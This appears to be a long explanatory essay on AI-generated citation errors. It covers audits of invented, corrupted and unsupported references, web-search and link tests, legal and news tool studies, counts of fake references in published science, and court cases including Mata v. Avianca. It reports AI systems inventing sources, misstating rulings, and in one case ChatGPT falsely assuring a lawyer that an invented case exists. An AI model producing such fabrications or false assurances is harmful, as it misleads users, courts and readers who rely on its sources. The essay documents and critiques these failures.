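Title similarity is the share of the words in the two titles that appear in both. References that scored below 80 counted as hallucinated. A reference with the right authors and year but a title similarity of only half would score 70 and count as hallucinated, even though a reader could probably find the paper.

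Naser also tried a cutoff of 65 instead of 80. The rate fell from 56.8% to 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45.3% to 16.7% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 11.4% to 9.3% for GPT-5-mini. A model with web search looked up 75 references between the two cutoffs and classified 71 as real. Only 6% of the references below 80 bore no resemblance to any indexed publication. The lower cutoff is therefore a better guide to whether a work exists, and the higher one also flags many corrupted references.

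Topaz and colleagues also set a strict cutoff, counting a title as fabricated unless it was at least 90% similar to a real one. They accept that this could misclassify a heavily reworded title. Some of the references they call fabricated may therefore be corrupted versions of real ones, though they do not say how many.

Some references are hard to classify. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports a test of four models under five sets of instructions. In most cases, an automatic check left 36 to 61% of citations unresolved. The researchers examined 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, but they could not settle the other 15. Models would look much better in a test that ignored unresolved citations than in one that counted them as errors.

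Error rates depend on the prompt. In Naser's audit, every model did worse when he asked for "recent and influential" works than when he asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. The overall error rate was 74.1% for the first request and 55.0% for the second. Both are higher than the audit's average of about 42%, apparently because they cover only some of the prompts. When he asked the same questions without requesting references, none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal reference.

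The audit's rate also varied by subject, from 26.6% for artificial intelligence and language processing to 39.4% for biomedical research and 50.1% for structural engineering, which publishes more of its work in subscription journals. Rates also vary within a single field. Naser recounts that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. The guessing view predicts all these differences, because a model should have to guess more often about works that its training text rarely mentions.

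### Old and new models on the same test

Because of these differences, the best evidence of progress comes from giving an older and a newer model the same prompts and marking their answers the same way. Naser's audit allows two such comparisons. OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but the rate for Anthropic's small models rose from 48.8% with Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's rate also rose with the lower cutoff, from 19.2% to 22.8%, so the strict marking does not explain the increase.

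The OpenAI comparison is good evidence that developers can reduce these errors, and the Anthropic one shows that newer models are not always better. Both results are consistent with the guessing view that errors persist as long as developers have other priorities. A model's release date is therefore a poor guide to how far a reader should trust its references.

Comparisons between tests are much weaker evidence. When researchers gave the public version of ChatGPT-5 prompts based on orthopedic guidelines, it fabricated 195 of 2,736 references, or 7.1%. The rate for ChatGPT-4o mini was similar, at 7.9%, but *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* does not treat the figures as a trend, because the two tests used different guidelines, prompts and accounts, and differed in whether the models could browse the web. Fewer than half of ChatGPT-5's references were right in all seven details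 that the researchers checked.

### What web search improves

A model that can look up a paper has much less need to guess, but it still makes errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested three models with web search, the models got 83.6% of the individual details they should have supplied right and left out 10.1%. They invented only 1.8% and took 1.0% from a different paper. However, the researchers gave the models the title and first author of each paper, so the test did not measure whether they would invent a paper.

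Rao and Callison-Burch found that models got 92.7% of the details right for famous papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% to 41.4%. The models searched for nearly all the recent papers, so the errors came from what they found or how they used it. Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of the details right for the recent papers, GPT-5 56.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.7%, so some ways of combining search with a model work better than others.

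Author lists were a smaller problem here than in Topaz's test, partly because the marking was lenient. Rao and Callison-Burch checked only the first author's surname, which the prompt had supplied, and found it right 90.7% of the time. When they required every surname to match, the figure dropped to 79.6%. About a third of the entries that failed the stricter check left out some authors, and just over a quarter differed only in how the names were written.

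*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) explains why search does not solve the problem: a model still writes the reference itself and can alter the details while it processes the search results. In *GhostCite*, the rate of invalid citations ranged from 14.2% to 94.9% across 13 models, and turning on web search had no consistent effect. This suggests that web access alone is not enough, but it does not show how a model would do if it copied the details directly from a database.

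Links are easier to check, because a web address either leads to a page or does not. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answer to research questions. Between 5% and 18% did not work. The researchers then looked for the broken addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had probably been removed since. If it had none, they concluded that the model had invented the address. They put 3% to 13% of all the addresses in this second group, though some of those pages may have existed without being archived.

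Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report. Google's gave an average of 113 web addresses per question, and 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report, were apparently invented. OpenAI's gave 41 and invented 3.5% of them, or one or two per report. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect either system.

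In a second test, the researchers gave questions from 32 fields to Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer models. The share of broken addresses was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In medicine, Claude's share reached 17.4%. When the researchers gave the models a link-checking program, the share of confirmed broken addresses fell below 1% for all three. Invented links therefore seem to be one of the easiest source errors to fix, but a working link does not show that the page supports the claim.

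### Real sources that do not support the claim

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, directly measured whether the sources that models cite support their statements. Their program, SourceCheckup, splits a model's answer into separate statements and compares each one with the cited sources. They used it on seven models and 800 medical questions, which gave about 58,000 statement-source pairs, and had doctors independently assess some of the results.

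Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained something that their sources did not fully support. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half its answers contained at least one such statement. If the unsupported statements were scattered at random, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵). More than half of GPT-4o's answers were, so unless its answers were very short, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of them. A reader who finds one unsupported statement in an answer therefore has reason to suspect the others.

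Lawyers need to know whether a cited case exists and what it decided. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations for one of them, Lexis+ AI. In spring 2024 the researchers asked the tools 202 questions, which they had registered in advance so that they could not select ones the tools got wrong. Some were bar exam questions, and others concerned recent changes in the law or rested on a false premise.

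They scored the answers by hand. An answer was accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it, and incomplete if the tool declined or gave no sources for a correct answer. It counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
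| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI matched the low rate of Lexis+ AI only because it left so many questions without a full answer, and its accurate answers barely outnumbered its hallucinated ones. Claude Opus 4.8's low fabrication rate has the same problem. Westlaw's higher rate may partly reflect its longer answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and so had more chances to include an error.

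Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for a rule about repaying fraudulent loans, but the Court had decided the opposite. In another answer, the tool attributed a defendant's promise to the court. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI named a real case by a different judge.

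Magesh and colleagues consider these errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to notice. Like GPT-4o's answer about the dead cat, they are also harder for the guessing view to explain, because a tool that retrieves a decision and then states it backwards already had the information. The imitation view predicts misreadings like these, but poor retrieval explains some of them, and the tools date from late 2023 and early 2024.

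News answers show similar problems. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested chatbots' answers to news questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked the chatbots to use reporting from the journalists' own outlets where possible, and then rated 2,709 answers.

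In one test of AI assistants, 45% of answers had a significant problem of some kind, and 31% had a significant problem with sources. The second figure includes answers that gave no sources, so it doesn't measure only unsupported citations. Gemini accounts for much of it, with source problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In one answer, Gemini attributed claims about Elon Musk to Radio France but linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of them. The Radio France program was satire, but Gemini presented it as fact.

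The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the second. This is encouraging, though the second test used the chatbots' free versions and the first apparently did not. The share of questions that the chatbots declined also fell, from 3% to 0.5%, so the improvement did not come from declining more often. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the 2025 figures when it covered the EBU's concerns the following July.

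### What a test of current models would have to measure

As of spring 2026, models without search still often invented references, some far more often than others. The results for unsupported citations come from SourceCheckup, the legal test and the broadcasters' test, which all used systems from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 tests of models with search checked links and bibliographic details but not whether the sources supported the claims, so the evidence doesn't show whether current models cite real sources more faithfully than those earlier systems did.

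*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates three questions about a source in a health answer: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. For example, a study of ten patients may exist and support a claim about a drug but be too weak a basis for taking it. A program can mostly check whether a source exists, but the other two questions need people who know the subject, and even they will sometimes disagree. In the legal test, a second rater agreed with the original label for 85.4% of a sample of answers, so a difference of a few percentage points between two models would mean little.

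A useful test would put the same questions to successive versions of the same product, with search turned on, and record whether each version searched. It would cover obscure and recent works as well as famous ones. It would also include some questions that have no good source, because Kalai and colleagues expect a model to guess when its search finds nothing convincing. Researchers should report errors as a share of claims as well as of answers, so that long answers do not look worse just because they say more. They should also count how many good references a model withheld by declining to answer.

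They would also need to save the pages the model retrieved. If the right page was missing, better search might have prevented the error. If the model had the page and still misreported it, as Westlaw's tool seems to have done with some cases, developers would have to improve how the model reads its sources or add a step that compares each claim with the text.

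## Invented references in published science

Chatbot tests measure what a model writes before anyone checks it. A published paper has authors who are responsible for it, and moderators, editors or reviewers who decide whether to accept it. The accountability view depends on these people catching invented references in practice.

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, nearly published an invented reference himself. He told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that models hallucinate, so he checked the citations, but the journal's editor still queried one. The chatbot had added it, and the work it cited does not exist. Topaz's team and another group have since counted invented references in published papers.

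### Counting references that match nothing

In the larger count, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers dated from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed yet), and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

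The researchers asked only whether a work with the cited title exists, and they worked in four steps:

1. A program searched for each title in two large indexes of scholarly work and matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The program extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
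4. The researchers looked up the rest on Google Scholar. They accepted a title if Google Scholar had a clear record of it or showed that several papers had cited it.

A reference that fails all four steps may still be real. It may come from a regional journal that the databases do not cover, or the program may have garbled its title. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not label any single reference as hallucinated. References also went unmatched before language models, at a fairly stable rate until late 2022, so they treated that rate as ordinary error and counted only the excess. In simplified form:

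estimated hallucination rate = unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before language models.

If 0.8% of references went unmatched before and 1.2% do now (hypothetical figures), the estimate is the difference, 0.4%. Subtracting cancels out any mistake that the program makes equally often every year.

The method misses a corrupted reference whose title is right, even if all the listed authors are wrong, and it can't detect unsupported citations. It may also miss an invented work that several papers have already cited, because the last step would accept it.

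The estimate of references invented by language models is too high if ordinary error has grown since 2022, for instance because authors now cite more works that the databases do not cover. Paper mills, which sell authorship of papers, may also have invented more references without using a model. And a reference to a real work will look invented if a model rewords the title heavily enough. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless think their figures are very likely too low. They also found more unmatched references in arXiv papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI-assisted writing, which is good evidence that language models are a major cause.

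| Archive | Estimated share of references hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

These numbers add up to about 12,700 for the month. The estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025 is partly a projection, because it assumes trends up to August continued until December.

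### Who cites them and who gets the credit

Most papers with invented references have only a few of them among many good ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Both rises were larger on SSRN, at 7.4 and 2.0 points. An editor who rejects obviously bad papers will therefore miss most of the problem.

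Zhao and colleagues compared researchers whose papers contained invented references with others who published in the same field at the same time. Before 2023, the last authors on the affected papers, who in many fields are the senior ones, had published 62.1% fewer papers than their peers on arXiv, 73.2% fewer on SSRN and 27.4% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 they had largely caught up. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of invented references than large teams. Both patterns make sense, because newcomers know less of the literature and a small team has fewer people who might notice a strange title.

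Author names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than those in real ones to match an existing researcher. The researchers they did match tended to be more prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those credited in comparable real references. They were also somewhat more likely to have male names. A model that fills in references with names common in the field would produce this pattern.

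The real references in the affected papers also skewed toward prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models favor well-known researchers even when they recommend real works. But inexperienced authors may cite well-known researchers more often even without using a model.

### A stricter count in biomedicine

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to the medical journal The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for individual fabricated references. They scanned about 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central made available between January 2023 and February 18, 2026, and kept the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, a number that leads to a record in the main index of medical research.

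A program compared each reference with the record its identifier led to and flagged mismatches. Another program and a language model then removed mismatches that looked like formatting problems or shortened titles. The team searched for the remaining references in four databases, including Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated only if it appeared in none of them.

Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The figure rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Review articles, which summarize other research and often inform clinical guidelines, had a rate 57% higher than other papers.

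The sharp rise began in mid-2024, as in Zhao's data. Topaz and colleagues point out that a paper typically takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so AI-assisted papers reached the archive late. But this delay can't explain the same timing in preprints, which authors post without waiting for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors began to use AI search and research assistants around then, and that these tools produce citations automatically.

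The two counts differ by much more than the difference in coverage can explain. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper, so this is roughly 0.013% of the references they checked. Zhao's estimate for the same archive a few months earlier was 0.27%, about 20 times as high.

Much of the gap probably arises because the Lancet team excluded the 23% of references that had no identifier, which it described as mostly websites, books and other works that PubMed does not index. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so it could be counted only if a person or program had attached another paper's identifier to it. A reader made this point in the comments on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), and suspected that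 publishers' matching software often supplies the wrong identifier.

The Lancet team also tried hard to avoid false accusations. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and found the system right 91% of the time. The team did not measure what share of all fabricated references the system finds, and it designed its filters to let reworded titles pass. The Lancet figure is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao's estimate includes more of the fabricated references but may also include some real ones.

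A third count suggests that the Lancet figure is far too low. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), Nature's news team worked with Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software. The software scored more than 4,000 publications from 2025, chosen at random from five large publishers, and the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65, at least one reference was to a work that did not seem to exist. The references in another 22 were real, and the journalists could not reach a conclusion about the other 13.

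In the Nature sample, 65 of 4,000 publications had invalid references. That is 1.6%, or about one in 62, compared with the Lancet team's one in 458 for the same year. The comparison is rough because the Nature sample covered all subjects. If the rate held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would have invalid references. The true number may be higher, because the software also rated a few hundred publications as carrying some risk, and nobody checked those by hand.

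### What moderators and reviewers let through

Volunteer moderators screen papers before arXiv posts them but do not routinely check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted papers. Rejecting weak papers therefore removes some invented references. But moderators accept far more papers than they reject, and an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent citations were in papers they accepted.

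Journals removed an even smaller share of the hallucinated references from the biology preprints they went on to publish. The researchers checked the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. This is strong evidence that journals seldom fix the references in papers they accept. The data don't include papers that journals rejected because of invented references, so we can't tell from them how many there were.

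Joe Shockman, the head of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that his software flags about ten times as many citations in submissions as in published work. This suggests that publishers stop a large proportion of these citations, although his company has an interest in selling the checks. Journals also reject many papers for other reasons, which would lower the rate in print even if nobody checked the references. Authors can also send a rejected paper elsewhere.

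Editors who check for invented references find many of them. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match published ones, then checks them by hand.

A journal's influence is only a rough guide to the reliability of its references. In Zhao's PubMed Central sample, the most influential tenth of journals had a clearly lower rate of invented references, and the least influential tenth had a clearly higher one. Among the rest, the rate varied between 0.11% and 0.24%, with no consistent link to influence.

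Computer scientists publish much of their best work at peer-reviewed conferences. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools, found more than 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the leading AI conferences. A separate analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three language-processing conferences found at least one potentially hallucinated citation in about 0.3% of papers in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

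In the clearest before-and-after comparison, though a small one, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, checked every paper from four supercomputing conferences in 2021 and 2025. They flagged references automatically, without AI, and examined each flagged one by hand. They found no nonexistent or substantially reworded titles in 2021, but 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. They also found 46 references in 2025 in which most of the listed authors were wrong, and none in 2021.

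In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 SIGCSE conference proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. This count includes some corrupted references, such as one with a real title and venue whose listed authors were all well-known researchers who had not written the paper.

Even journal editors have published such references in their own writing. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) describes an editorial on academic freedom by two coeditors of the journal that printed it. Retraction Watch found that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, is investigating.

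### Citation errors before language models

Reviewers never checked references thoroughly. The misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury traced through reference lists had passed review many times, and so had a few references to nonexistent works. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025), the librarian Aaron Tay traces a reference to an education paper that was never written. Papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, cite it.

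Google Scholar creates some entries solely from other papers' reference lists, so a person who looks up an invented work may find a record of it. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. Checking a reference against Google Scholar alone is therefore becoming less reliable.

Authors have also long cited real works for claims those works don't support. In a 2025 meta-analysis of studies of medical journals, Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas estimated that about 17% of quotations, meaning any claims attributed to a source, were inaccurate, and that about half of these errors were serious. Unsupported citations by human authors were therefore far more common than invented references now are in published papers, at least by Zhao's estimate of 0.27% for PubMed Central.

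Invented references were rare before language models began producing them. They are easier to detect than misquotations, which is partly why researchers have counted them first. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations of real works are the bigger problem, and that nobody is close to being able to detect them.

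### Bans, checks and corrections

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit papers with "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. His examples, in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, include hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the chatbot. After the ban, these authors can post only work that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted.

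Dietterich justified the rule on the same grounds as the accountability view, that each author who signs a paper takes full responsibility for it, "irrespective of how the contents were generated" (quoted in Research Information). But a ban deters people only if someone is likely to notice an invented reference, and arXiv's moderators already handle about 1,000 papers a day.

Publishers and journals respond differently to invented references. Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain them, while Taylor & Francis and Sage may ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions. Johnston bars authors from resubmitting such a paper to her journal.

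Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, want every published paper with a hallucinated reference retracted, because its authors took responsibility for all of it. Topaz would retract papers whose conclusions depend on works that do not exist, but he prefers a correction when one or two hallucinated references are incidental to the findings. Many cases may fit that description, since 91% of the papers his team identified had no more than two, though one paper had 18 among the 30 references checked.

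At the time of the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The publishers may not have known about the invented references, since the rate had risen steeply and many of the papers were probably recent.

Corrections sometimes depend on luck. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac got an automatic notice that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognize the cited work and reported it. The reference was a corrupted version of one of his preprints, and the journal corrected it about two months later. Nobody gets such a notice if a model invents the authors as well.

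Checking references before publication would prevent much of this, but automatic checkers make mistakes too. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that one checker, CiteAudit, caught all 2,500 fake references in a test but also flagged 167 of 3,586 genuine ones, or 4.7%. Fakes make up a much smaller share of the references in real papers. If three of 1,000 references were invented, the same error rates would produce three correct alarms and about 46 false ones, so someone would still have to check each alarm by hand.

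The organizers of ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, have shown that this is feasible. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in the submissions and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for manual checking. The organizers rejected every paper in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but did not say how many papers that was.

Rules that rely on authors to report their own use of AI seem to work badly. All four conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied required authors to disclose AI use, but no paper disclosed using it to generate citations. In one paper, a web address in a genuine reference ended with a tag that ChatGPT adds, though the authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammar.

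Nobody appears to have measured whether arXiv's ban has reduced invented references. Zhao's data end nine months before the ban, and the Lancet team's end three months before it. The moderators also have more papers to screen. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 40,363 submissions to arXiv in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. On October 1 arXiv began limiting each author to two papers a month, but it still received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). 澎湃新闻 (2026) reported that Dietterich said arXiv was testing moderation tools based on language models, but that they were far from ready for use.

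A fall in the rate alone would not show that the ban had worked, because the models may be improving. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever invented references. To separate the two effects, researchers could repeat Zhao's count on arXiv and on a preprint server without a ban. Better models should lower the rate on both, so a larger fall on arXiv would suggest that the ban had an effect.

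## Documented cases in courts, official reports and software

An invented reference in a journal can go unchallenged for years. Courts should catch such references sooner, because each side's lawyers have a reason to look up what the other side cites. Court records also show in unusual detail how invented sources get into a document and how people respond when asked about them.

### Mata v. Avianca

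Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York in 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that gives passengers on international flights two years to sue. Mata's lawyers wanted earlier decisions holding that a bankruptcy suspends this time limit.

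Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how two lawyers came to file invented cases. Steven Schwartz did the research, but his firm's database gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine." He asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, then asked for supporting cases, then for more, and ChatGPT invented them. Schwartz could not practice in Castel's court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the filing under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases.

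The lawyers then had several chances to correct the filing:

1. On March 15, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cited cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it.
2. The court could not find several of the cases either, and on April 11 and 12 it ordered LoDuca to produce copies.
3. On April 25, LoDuca filed a set of decisions that Schwartz had put together. Six of them were ChatGPT's inventions, and they were only excerpts.
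4. On May 4, the court ordered LoDuca to explain why it should not sanction him. Schwartz admitted on May 25 that the cases came from ChatGPT.

Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the six, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main legal databases. He gave two accounts of when he asked. In his May 25 affidavit, he said ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable, which suggested he had asked before filing. On June 6 he said he had asked only after the May 4 order, when he already suspected the case was fake. Either way, the answer was poor evidence, because the GhostCite test showed that models are bad at judging whether a citation is valid.

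In form, *Varghese* looked like a decision of a federal appeals court. It named three real judges and had a docket number and a page reference to the official reports, though both numbers belonged to other cases. The content made little sense. The claim starts out as one for the wrongful death of George Varghese and turns into one by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to board because it had overbooked his flight. The decisions that *Varghese* itself cites include all three kinds of source error:

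- *Fabricated:* *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital Corp.* does not exist, and a different case appears at the page given for it.
- *Corrupted:* *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a Supreme Court decision from 1996, but *Varghese* presents it as a 2008 decision of a lower court.
- *Unsupported:* *In re Rimstat* is real and the reference to it is correct, but the decision does not discuss the bankruptcy rule at issue. It concerns sanctions for misconduct by lawyers.

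Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to send his ruling to Mata and to every judge named as the author of an invented decision. He did not order an apology, because he thought a forced one would not be sincere. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca questioned the cases.

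### How many cases courts have found

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. That spring it held 129 cases from 12 countries, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. A year later he had identified 1,352. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026.

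Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the entries on October 12 and counted 1,492 from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The pattern is similar in the United Kingdom, where Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a separate list that reached 100 entries in October. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), he provisionally attributes 64% to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their firms. The rest are mixed or unclear.

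Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, whom Willison quotes, attributes this to the cost of lawyers in the United States, which leaves many people dependent on free or cheap AI tools. That is plausible, but the shares do not show that people without lawyers make the mistake more often, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI.

Both lists include cases in which nobody has established that AI was involved. Charlotin generally requires a court to have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, but he also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged and never confirmed. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly. People misquoted cases and copied wrong references long before chatbots existed, so some of the suspected cases may be ordinary human errors.

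The lists also can't show how common the problem is. They miss invented cases that no one noticed and those that a judge noticed but didn't mention. A rise in the count could mean that more people are filing invented cases, that judges are more alert to them, or that more people are sending Charlotin examples. An entry doesn't necessarily mean that a court punished anyone, since many record only a warning. The lists are good evidence that the problem occurs in many kinds of court, and they give a minimum number of times courts have dealt with it.

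Counts of AI-related court cases also depend on which problems they include. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one of them, which involved no invented case law, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked it for a statement that would make a judge "weep when reading." The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but left the offender's four-year sentence in place.

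### A prosecutor's nonexistent authority

State prosecutors have made the same mistake. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a boy for a serious offense he allegedly committed at age 11. Her written record of the decision cited a 2024 case, *R v J*, three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers received the record in October, looked for *R v J* and found that it did not exist.

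The prosecutor told the High Court that the citation was an error and she had meant *R v JTB*, a House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had attributed to *R v J* did not appear in *R v JTB* either. As Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome. They reasoned that the question was whether the principles in her record were wrong in law, whatever she had cited for them. Some were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the criticisms of the others.

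In its judgment, [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), the court did not say how *R v J* got into the record. The Guardian understands that it came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The citation was certainly false, but the court made no finding that AI produced it, so AI's role is only suspected.

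The CPS had already admitted in July that it had put hallucinated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. A junior barrister had questioned the cases internally shortly before the other side did. Legal Futures reports that senior managers then reviewed 78 other cases handled by the lawyer responsible and found no similar problems. The review was sensible, but it could not find such mistakes in other lawyers' work.

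### Real decisions with invented contents

A search for *R v J* will find nothing, but searching is much less useful when the cited case exists. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing cited real decisions but misdescribed them and attributed invented quotations to them. When he learned that the quotations did not exist, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

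The lawyer presumably knew that models invent things, since he chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had rules on using AI and had given training to over 200 of its staff. The judge imposed no penalty on the firm itself. To correct the filing properly, the lawyer needed to read the decisions and compare them with his argument, which he had apparently not done the first time.

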